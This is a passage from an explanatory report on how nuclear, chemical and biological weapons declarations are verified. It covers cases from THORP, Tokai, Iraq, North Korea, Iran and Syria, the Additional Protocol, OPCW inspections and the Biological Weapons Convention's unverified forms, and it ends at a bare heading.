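A leak at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield tested how quickly accounts reveal a large loss. A pipe broke inside a heavily shielded concrete cell and spilled dissolved fuel onto the floor. The operator learned of the leak on 20 April 2005, at least eight months after it started. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* reports that 83,000 litres had collected by then, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. The plutonium amounted to 20 significant quantities, though it never left the building.

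The liquid escaped before it reached the tank where the plant would have measured it, so the loss appeared as a difference between the plutonium in the incoming fuel and the amount the plant recovered. In the summer of 2004 that difference was 0.59 percent for one run of fuel, just outside the normal margin of 0.45 percent. The US Department of Energy reports in a bulletin on the accident that this did not concern the accounting staff. In March 2005 the difference reached 3 percent. According to Modern Power Systems, an independent check confirmed the figure, but staff attributed it to the complexity of that run and carried on. The difference was 3.9 percent on 13 April and 9 percent the next day. On 18 April staff calculated that liquid had escaped during three runs, and the plant shut down.

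Material accounting gave a better indication of the leak than the instruments did. A gauge that should have shown liquid on the cell floor had stuck, and when staff reset it the reading jumped from 0.2 m to 1.8 m, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Operators had also failed to act on uranium found in samples from the floor drain. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* reports that the regulator considered metal fatigue the most likely cause of the break. A suspended tank swayed when its contents were stirred, and neither the designers nor those who changed its operation around 1997 had properly considered the effect on the pipes.

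The leak worsened in January 2005, when the pipe severed (World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*), so much of the loss probably came late. Even so, the plant took about a month to act on a 3 percent discrepancy that a second check had confirmed. Nobody at THORP was trying to hide anything. Staff who see many harmless discrepancies learn to explain them away, and a thief would benefit from the same habit. For comparison, an annual balance at the example plant, where the standard deviation is 80 kg, would have about a 64 percent chance of flagging a 160 kg loss.

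### The shortfall at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected in the 25 years since it opened, and denied that anyone had taken it (The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003)). The plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes, so the shortfall was about 3 percent of the expected total, or almost 26 significant quantities.

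Japan's science ministry (MEXT) explained in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003) that the 206 kg was a cumulative shipper/receiver difference, not MUF. Power stations cannot weigh the plutonium inside spent fuel, so they calculate it from how the reactor ran. Tokai measured the plutonium only after dissolving the fuel. The gap between the two figures could therefore come from errors in the calculation as well as from missing material.

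Dawn reported that in January the ministry presumed 94 kg had gone unmeasured into waste water. By April the ministry had raised this to 106 kg, which it said was in highly radioactive liquid waste or in glass made from that waste, and it attributed another 29 kg to short-lived isotopes (The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003)). That leaves 71 kg. The ministry also listed errors in the reactor calculations and plutonium stuck to fragments of fuel casing as causes.

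The IAEA endorsed the revised figures. It had inspected Tokai since 1977, and in 1996 it had agreed with Japan to take random samples of the liquid waste. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency expected the corrected amounts to match its own data. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said he remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

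Independent sampling makes this explanation much stronger than the ministry's word alone. But the explanation came very late and concerned the part of the accounts that is easiest to abuse. The glossary uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries, such as transfers to waste, that an operator could adjust to hide a diversion if inspectors did not check them. Waste is also hard to measure accurately. The IAEA expects errors of 5 percent or more in sampling highly active liquid waste, compared with a fraction of a percent for the plant's main product. An operator that had stolen plutonium would also be likely to claim that it had gone into the waste.

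### Can a large plant meet the detection goal?

In a 1990 paper, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the IAEA faced technical and political obstacles to meeting its safeguards goals at plants that handle nuclear material in bulk. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls the paper seminal and builds on it. The technical criticism follows from the arithmetic above, because measurement error grows with the amount of plutonium that passes through a plant, while the amount needed for a bomb stays at a few kilograms.

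Others disagreed at the time. In July 1990 a newsletter of the American Physical Society (1990) published J. E. Lovett's *International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective*. The IAEA's own position is closer to the critics' than that title suggests. The agency acknowledges in its glossary that if measurements are poor or a plant's throughput is very large, the probability of detecting a diversion into MUF is low. It therefore combines accounting with other measures. A thief who defeats the annual balance still has to get plutonium out of a shielded plant past radiation detectors and cameras, without disturbing a seal or being caught in a random check.

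Miller's side has the stronger argument about the balance itself, and the newer measurement values do not change that. It is harder to say whether the combination meets the goal. Inspectors can calculate the chance of picking an empty can, but the chance that a camera will catch a theft depends on a route and a method that only the thief knows. In an ordinary state the thief might be the operator, watched by the state's own inspectors, but the IAEA exists to detect diversion by the state itself, which controls the building, the staff and the national accounts.

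Critics also disagree with the IAEA about where to spend effort. The agency has moved towards "integrated safeguards", which combine inspections at declared plants with a wider search for undeclared material and sites. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* warns against pursuing the wider search at the expense of better accounting at declared plants. Trade records and satellite images are unlikely to reveal that 8 kg has left a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, so the wider search cannot replace careful measurement inside the plant.

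## What happens when a state leaves material or sites out of its nuclear declaration?

A material balance covers only the material recorded in the accounts. If a state never declares a store of uranium, that uranium appears in neither the opening nor the closing inventory, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) can be zero while the state works on a bomb.

Before 1991, Iraq was learning to enrich uranium without declaring all the sites involved. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from the 0.7 percent found in nature, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where they confirmed that the fuel for its research reactors was present. Some of the enrichment work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not visit, and Iraq was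 installing electromagnetic separators at Tarmiya, an undeclared site. The agency learned the scale of the programme only after the Gulf War, when Security Council resolution 687 of April 1991 gave its inspectors far wider access.

Accounting gave the declared fuel some protection. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a plan to extract highly enriched uranium from that fuel and quickly build one bomb. Inspectors would probably have found the fuel missing at a later visit, though perhaps too late to prevent the bomb. The war ended the plan before then.

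Iraq's agreement with the IAEA covered all its nuclear material, whether declared or not, but on routine inspections, inspectors went only to agreed points in declared facilities. Agreements of this type let the agency make a "special inspection" elsewhere if the state's information is inadequate. The agency first used that power in 1993, over suspected undeclared material in North Korea.

### North Korea's initial report

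North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and brought its inspection agreement into force on 10 April 1992, almost five years late. On 4 May it sent the IAEA its initial report, which lists nuclear material and serves as the opening inventory for all later material balances. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) recounts that the report included a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 g of plutonium and said this was all it had ever separated, in a single campaign in 1990.

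The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, about 4.7 percent of which decays into americium-241 each year. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. Plutonium from one reprocessing campaign should all have the same separation date. The waste allows a second check because it retains traces of plutonium with the same mix of isotopes as the product.

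Neither the plutonium nor the waste from North Korea's reprocessing matched its account. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium was inconsistent with the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and waste were inconsistent with each other and with a single reprocessing campaign. Fischer writes that the agency's analyses showed that North Korea had carried out several campaigns and so had separated more plutonium than it declared. The agency could not tell from the samples whether the extra amount was grams or kilograms.

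Examining more waste might have settled that question. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that North Korea had left out of its declaration and had tried to disguise with trees and other camouflage. Structures of this type usually store nuclear waste. Inspectors briefly visited one suspected waste site in September 1992 and saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level.

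On 9 February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, requested access to two sites under the special inspection clause. North Korea refused because it considered the sites military and because the agency had used information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the initial report. In a paper that the United Nations (1995) circulated, North Korea called the inconsistencies "a deliberate fabrication" by the agency's staff. North Korea could have tested that claim by letting inspectors sample the disputed waste. Instead, in 1994, it unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct what had happened in the core.

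### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's board approved the model text of the additional protocol, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. The older agreements concentrate on nuclear material. Under the protocol, a state also declares much of what it would need to produce such material in secret:

- uranium mines and the plants that concentrate the ore
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material
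- factories that make centrifuge parts and other listed equipment, and exports of such equipment
- every building on a nuclear site, with its use
- plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years

Under these rules Iraq would have had to describe the other buildings at Tuwaitha, and inspectors could have asked to see them.

The protocol calls such visits complementary access. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours or less if its inspectors are already at the site and want to see another building there. Inspectors can ask to see any place on a declared nuclear site, but elsewhere they need a reason, such as a question about the state's declaration or a wish to take samples at a particular spot. The state may protect military or commercial secrets as long as the inspectors can still settle their question. Complementary access is less accusatory than a special inspection,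 which Fischer says proved "very confrontational".

Environmental sampling works because handling uranium leaves dust that is very hard to remove. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles. A particle with well over 0.7 percent uranium-235 has been through an enrichment plant somewhere. The agency began taking these samples in the 1990s at places its inspectors could already visit, and the protocol extended this to other locations. But a particle is poor evidence of how much uranium was present, and it may have arrived on second-hand equipment.

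The agency can use open sources and foreign intelligence even without the protocol. Fischer considers the images of North Korea a useful precedent. But governments that supply intelligence have their own motives, and the agency had a stronger case in North Korea because it had already found signs of a problem in its own samples.

The Additional Protocol binds only the states that accept it, and a government that wants to hide a plant has an obvious reason to refuse. Iran applied it without ratifying it from late 2003 until early 2006, and again from 2016 until 2021.

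### South Africa and South Korea

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The IAEA then had to judge whether the declared uranium was everything the enrichment plant had produced.

Inspectors worked from the plant's old operating records, which show how much uranium went in, how much enriched product came out and how much depleted uranium remained. The uranium-235 in the feed should equal the total in the product and the depleted uranium. A plant whose depleted uranium contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 needs about 218 kg of natural uranium to make 1 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium, and has 217 kg of depleted uranium left over. If the depleted uranium actually contained 0.29 percent, the plant would have had almost 22 g more uranium-235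 available for each kilogram of product. Over 1,000 kg of product, the difference would be nearly 22 kg, close to the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity for highly enriched uranium.

The agency found an apparent discrepancy in the South African figures. It concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration, given the normal uncertainties. South Africa also let inspectors visit places beyond those it had declared and talk to people who had worked on the programme. The agency could not have excluded an error of a few kilograms, but South Africa had already given up its weapons and had little reason to hide material.

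South Korea's omissions were much smaller. Its additional protocol entered into force in February 2004. In August, around the time of its first declaration under the protocol, it told the IAEA that scientists had enriched about 0.2 g of uranium with lasers in 2000. It also acknowledged that scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s. The skill shown in the laser experiments mattered more than the amount of uranium, because they had reached enrichment levels of up to 77 percent uranium-235.

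The protocol had expanded what South Korea had to declare and where inspectors could go, so they were more likely to discover the experiments anyway. In November 2004 the board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the Security Council. In the inequality for firms, a higher p made silence riskier and the mild response kept r low. A less friendly state could also see the outcome as leniency towards an American ally.

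### Iran, from 2002 to the strikes of June 2025

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran's rules at the time required it to give details of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so the unfinished building at Natanz was not in itself a violation. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then established that Iran had for years imported, processed and enriched uranium without reporting it. They also found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said these came from imported centrifuge parts, and by 2005 the agency judged that most of the evidence supported this explanation. The particles were evidence that Iran had secretly bought centrifuge parts, but they did not show that it had made highly enriched uranium.

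The IAEA first investigated Iran from 2002 to 2015, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). The agency paused its investigation during the nuclear deal with Iran, and a new one has run since 2019. Inspectors found uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran has not credibly explained where the uranium came from or where it is now, as Newsday reported in June 2026. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a weapons programme that Iran ended in 2003.

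On 31 May 2025 the IAEA reported on four places where Iran had kept undeclared material or carried out undeclared work. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* describes the report as clear evidence that Iran violated its obligations, but notes that the agency found no evidence of a current secret programme. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over these places.

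Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its checks when the bombing started and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month.

### Losing track of declared uranium

Before the strikes, the IAEA's main problem in Iran was undeclared material. Since then, it has also lost track of most of the material Iran declared. It estimated that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent uranium-235. At 60 percent, that uranium would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further.

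"Continuity of knowledge" is the agency's term for an unbroken record of where material is, based on measurements, seals, cameras and visits. Once the record breaks, inspectors have to find the material and measure it again. The June 2026 report called a check on Iran's enriched uranium "long overdue" after nearly a year without access, as quoted in Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*.

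Several attempts to restore access failed. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June 2025 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the president signed the law on 2 July. On 9 September the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the agency reported on 12 November that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement. The agency's board passed a resolution on 20 November demanding information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

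On 27 February 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, according to the Associated Press, which saw a copy of the report (PBS News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*, 2026). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the next day and again hit nuclear facilities.

As of 19 November 2026, the IAEA's latest report on Iran is GOV/2026/63, dated 13 November. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes Grossi's statement in the report that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". Inspectors could not verify the 440.9 kg, or a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published the report in Persian, correctly pointed out that this does not prove that Iran has diverted anything. However, the uncertainty now covers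 material that inspectors had once measured.

Shortly before the June 2025 strikes, Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and they never had a chance to confirm the declaration. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency acknowledged in its November report that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

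The agency can still do some monitoring in Iran. Its inspectors checked the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, and Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. Satellites can show new roofs and cleared tunnels, but they could miss a few hundred kilograms of uranium, which would fit in a small storeroom.

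Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to account for all the uranium. Suppose they recover 400 kg of the 440.9 kg and Iran says the strikes destroyed or scattered the rest. The missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, just under one significant quantity. Inspectors would have to search the rubble to judge whether Iran was telling the truth. Iran could conveniently blame the strikes for missing material, much as the operator of a reprocessing plant can blame losses to waste.

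### What the board and the Security Council can do

The IAEA's board can call on a state to correct a breach. It can also suspend technical assistance and report the state to the Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorize force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either. Wasil (2024) concludes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that enforcement therefore often depends on the preferences of individual states, especially the great powers.

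| Case | IAEA board | Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Found non-compliance in July 1991 and reported it | Had already ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme, after a war |
| North Korea, 1993–94 | Found non-compliance and decided to report it on 1 April 1993; suspended technical assistance in June 1994 | "Invited" North Korea to comply in May 1993; discussed sanctions in 1994 |
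| South Africa, 1991–93 | Made no finding of non-compliance | Received no referral |
| South Korea, 2004 | Expressed serious concern | Received no referral |
| Iran, 2005–15 | Found non-compliance in September 2005; reported it in February 2006 | Imposed sanctions from December 2006; endorsed the nuclear deal in 2015 |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Found non-compliance on 12 June 2025; voted to report it on 9 September 2026 | Heard Grossi on 27 October 2026 |

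The Council's members had declared in January 1992 that they would take "appropriate measures" against violations that the IAEA reported, but Fischer finds that they were reluctant to do so over North Korea. The United States negotiated instead. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its programme in return for two power reactors and fuel oil, and inspectors would have to wait at least five to seven years to see the disputed waste sites. In Fischer's interpretation, Washington could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but not further separation. The arrangement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

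In Iran's case, the board made its referral almost 15 months after its latest finding. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) says the agency's statute makes reporting mandatory, but that the board deferred it to give Iran time to change course. China, Russia and Iran argued that the referral had no legal basis, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. The resolution passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions.

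Few expected the IAEA board's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council to achieve much. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), because Russia and China could block any new measure. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal had foreseen this problem and included a "snapback" clause. It let a party bring back the earlier UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, and the old resolutions returned that September. Russia and China dispute that this was valid, and Iran did not restore access to the bombed sites.

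### A detection success and an enforcement failure?

Iran can reasonably be considered a success of detection. Inspectors identified undeclared uranium in small samples from places where Iran denied any nuclear work, and they had detailed figures for the declared stock until June 2025. After the agency lost access, it publicly acknowledged what it could no longer verify.

The success has limits. Exiles rather than inspectors revealed Natanz. If Western officials are right about the traces, the agency found them about 16 years after the programme ended. Even before the war, the agency could no longer fully monitor Iran's centrifuge production, because Iran stopped applying the additional protocol in 2021 and later removed cameras. The case for success covers only the period up to June 2025, since the agency could not now promptly detect a diversion of the 440.9 kg.

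Enforcement has a mixed record too. Wasil credits the sanctions that followed the 2006 referral with bringing Iran to negotiate. The 2015 deal gave inspectors extensive access until the United States withdrew in 2018 and the deal unravelled. The later finding of non-compliance led to neither a settlement nor effective action by the Security Council. Israel and the United States used force without the Council's authority, and inspectors lost access to the uranium that was the main concern.

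Iran blames the attackers for the loss of monitoring. At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November 2026, its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet PressTV. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the same meeting. The attacks explain why inspectors left in June 2025, but they do not fully explain why Iran has also kept inspectors out of declared facilities that were not bombed, or why it has not reported where its uranium is.

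But Iran has a motive for silence even if it has diverted nothing. Both wars began within a day of an IAEA finding or report, which does not show that the agency caused them but affects how Iran sees the risk. A truthful declaration would list where the surviving uranium is stored, and Iran fears that its enemies would use the list to choose targets. Even if the IAEA promised to keep the list confidential, it could not guarantee that nobody would bomb the sites.

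## Why are chemical weapons declarations inspected and biological ones not?

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 and has never had inspectors. Its members fill in yearly forms that nobody checks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends inspectors into privately owned factories around the world.

The age of the treaties explains part of the difference. Diplomats wrote the biological treaty in the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, and finished the chemical one after the Cold War. Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect for, because an arsenal takes tonnes of particular substances that instruments can identify. A laboratory can grow a biological weapon from a few cells, using equipment that vaccine makers also own. Finally, chemical companies helped design inspections they could accept, whereas American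 drug companies opposed those proposed for biology.

### What a chemical plant has to declare

The chemical treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. It also covers many chemical plants that make nothing on the schedules.

| Category | Examples | A site must declare if it handles | Routine inspections start at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Almost any amount; laboratories making under 100 g a year for research or medicine are exempt | Every declared facility |
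| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and one step from mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Other chemical production facilities | Plants making unlisted carbon compounds | 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of one compound containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year |

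A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or testing protective equipment. Declarations cover the production, processing and use of Schedule 2 chemicals, but only the production of Schedule 3 chemicals and the unlisted compounds.

Most of the declared sites are "other chemical production facilities". Many of them have equipment that can make a drug ingredient one month and a pesticide the next, and some of that equipment could make a nerve agent. Yet the treaty requires these plants to declare little more than their location, their main activities and a broad range for total output, without naming the chemicals. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

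The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is on one of the treaty's schedules. But a plant has to declare that it makes a particular chemical only if that chemical is listed. The Novichok nerve agents were not on any schedule when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Members added them to Schedule 1 the following year.

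### From the plant to The Hague

The plant reports to a national authority, which compiles the country's declaration and sends it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* sets out the deadlines. A country must declare the past year's activities within 90 days of the year's end. The American phosgene plant must report by 28 February, so the US government has about a month to compile its declaration. Forecasts are due at least 90 days before the year begins for Schedule 1 chemicals, and at least 60 days before for Schedules 2 and 3.

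Countries also report their total imports and exports of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. The OPCW can compare what one country says it shipped with what another says it received, much as the IAEA compares shippers' and receivers' figures for plutonium. The chemical figures often disagree for harmless reasons, since two countries may treat mixtures differently or record a December shipment in different years. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that someone has diverted a chemical.

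Member states have declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites that are open to inspection. The OPCW used to plan 241 industry inspections a year, but it cut the number during the pandemic and planned 200 for each of 2024 and 2025. If it spread 200 inspections evenly, each site would get one about every 25 years. A firm with something to hide would face about a 4 percent chance of a visit in any year, and the inspectors might not find what it was hiding.

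The OPCW reinspects riskier Schedule 2 sites more often. It selects Schedule 3 sites and other production facilities randomly by computer, with weights based on geography and what it knows about each site. The treaty caps the combined yearly inspections of these two groups in any one country at three plus 5 percent of its sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive up to eight inspections a year and one with 1,000 can receive only 20, so countries with large chemical industries can have a smaller share of their sites inspected.

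### Managed access

A plant that makes unlisted compounds gets at least 120 hours' notice of an inspection. The managers brief the inspectors, who then tour the plant and look at records. The inspectors normally have 24 hours on site, compared with 96 at a Schedule 2 plant. They check the declaration against what they see, and they look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, especially signs that the plant is producing them.

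Five days might be enough to remove a few drums, but rebuilding a production line is harder. Inspectors can ask why a plant declared as making a mild solvent has corrosion-resistant reactors and unusually strong ventilation. The answer may be innocent, since pesticide makers need similar equipment.

A company may fear that inspectors will learn a recipe or a customer's name, so the treaty provides for managed access, which lets the host hide sensitive things as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. The host may put away papers, cover equipment, switch off computer screens and limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains scheduled chemicals. In a large complex, it may let inspectors pick some of the buildings at random instead of opening all of them. The host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides has no banned purpose.

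To test samples, inspectors can bring a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies each one from its fragments. They can set the software to display only matches with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty, so that it would show traces of sarin but not the company's own product.

Information that leaves the plant falls under the OPCW's confidentiality policy. Each state classifies what it hands over, staff see only what their work requires, and a commission helps settle disputes over breaches. A 2025 statement to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* called the policy essential because the inspections are intrusive. Because of the policy, outsiders cannot judge a plant's declaration for themselves and have to trust the OPCW.

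### Why has nobody asked for a challenge inspection?

Routine inspections go only to declared sites. Any member can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at a hidden site. The inspected state cannot refuse, though it can use managed access. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The IAEA's special inspections lack these terms, and North Korea refused one.

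The host must let the inspectors past the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their entering the country. Meanwhile, it must record the vehicles that leave, and the inspectors can monitor the exits. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours inside unless the host agrees to more.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. One interpretation is that the threat of a request is enough to make governments settle their doubts in private. The threat may also give states less reason to build secret plants, since they expect that inspectors could be sent anywhere.

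The other interpretation is that governments are afraid to use the procedure. The accuser has to name a site, which may reveal an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim to have been cleared. It may also retaliate with a request of its own.

American policy supports the more pessimistic interpretation. Since 2018 the United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of breaking the treaty but has not requested an inspection in either country. Deterrence cannot explain why a government would not request an inspection when it says the violation has already happened. Syria is a weaker example because a special decision in 2013 already let inspectors visit sites there that other members identified.

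### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by some counts. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, 27 production facilities and 26 locations in all. Inspectors confirmed that the declared facilities and the chemicals shipped out of the country in 2014 had been destroyed.

Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete, like the Iraqi and North Korean nuclear declarations. By 2021 the government had amended it at least 17 times. Syria said that one facility had never made chemical weapons, but the OPCW found evidence of nerve agent there. The OPCW also concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017, and chlorine on 25 March. If so, Syria either had not given up all its sarin in 2014 or had made more since.

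From 2014 an OPCW team compared Syria's declaration with samples, documents and interviews. It opened 26 issues and closed seven. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights. No member had faced that penalty before, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

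Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its report of 24 May, says that over 100 locations beyond the declared 26 may have played a part in the programme. By then its teams had visited more than 20. At that pace they would need more than four further years to see the rest. They had found:

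- buried, decaying barrels whose contents included two chemical warfare agents
- at least four locations that Syria might have to declare
- dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, which turned up during a visit in May
- thousands of pages of documents alongside the munitions

Nineteen issues were still open, and the OPCW could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete. The new government also does not fully control what is left. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site after someone reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Syria's delegate told the Security Council in January that mines and foreign attacks on suspected sites had also made the work harder, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

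In June 2026 Syria corrected its inherited declaration by adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions, according to its foreign minister in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August OPCW inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 of the bombs found in May. On 24 November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told its yearly conference that a team had that month identified equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA. The 100,000 "documents" in the headline may be pages, since a Syrian minister spoke of pages at the same conference, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The OPCW had counted more than 57,000 pages from handovers in January and March.

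The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, although the OPCW had reported in May that Syria had completed none of the measures demanded in 2020. The member states had changed the test the previous November, allowing the council to consider progress. This leniency was sensible because the new government can blame the weapons on its predecessor, so it can admit to them with little harm to itself and gain standing abroad. The Assad government would have had to admit to weapons it was still using.

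For a decade, inspectors had good reasons to disbelieve Syria's declaration. But they couldn't find the missing weapons without free access, and losing a vote was far too small a penalty to change Assad's mind.

### The biological forms

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and expanded the exchange in 1991. They call the forms confidence-building measures. A state fills them in by 15 April, covering the previous year:

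- high-containment laboratories and biological defence programmes
- unusual outbreaks of disease
- its policy on publishing research
- laws that carry out the treaty
- past offensive and defensive programmes, going back to 1946
- factories that make human vaccines

The forms are politically binding, meaning governments promised to submit them but no treaty clause requires it. A state that sends nothing faces no penalty. A secretariat of only a few people collects and circulates the forms but has no mandate to check them. Other states can ask questions but cannot insist on an answer.

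About 70 of 163 members (43 percent) submitted forms in 2010, and just over 100 of 185 (about 55 percent) did in 2023. Whether a country files is weak evidence of whether it is honest. A small country without a high-containment laboratory may send nothing because it has no official to fill in the form, and a country with a secret programme has a strong incentive to file on time.

The Soviet Union filed its first declaration forms in 1987, when it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The early forms covered laboratories and outbreaks but not offensive programmes, so the government could name a laboratory without saying what it was for. In 1979, anthrax spores had escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government maintained that the outbreak came from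 contaminated meat.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. A second senior scientist, Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992.

The question about past programmes first applied in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin's government admitted on the form that an offensive programme had continued until March 1992. It denied that the country had stockpiled weapons and left out much of what the defectors had described. The United States and Britain judged the form incomplete, and the three governments agreed that September to allow visits to one another's sites. Within a few years, the visits stopped after disputes over access to Russian military laboratories. According to later American reports, Russia's forms still don't show whether it dismantled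 the whole programme.

The forms therefore failed in the one serious case where we know the truth. They never revealed the Soviet programme while it was running, and the partial admission came from a new government after defectors had already talked. The forms are still useful among states that have nothing to hide, because a government that explains a new high-containment laboratory may reassure its neighbours. A false entry also gives other states something specific to challenge if evidence emerges later.

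### Why the protocol failed in 2001

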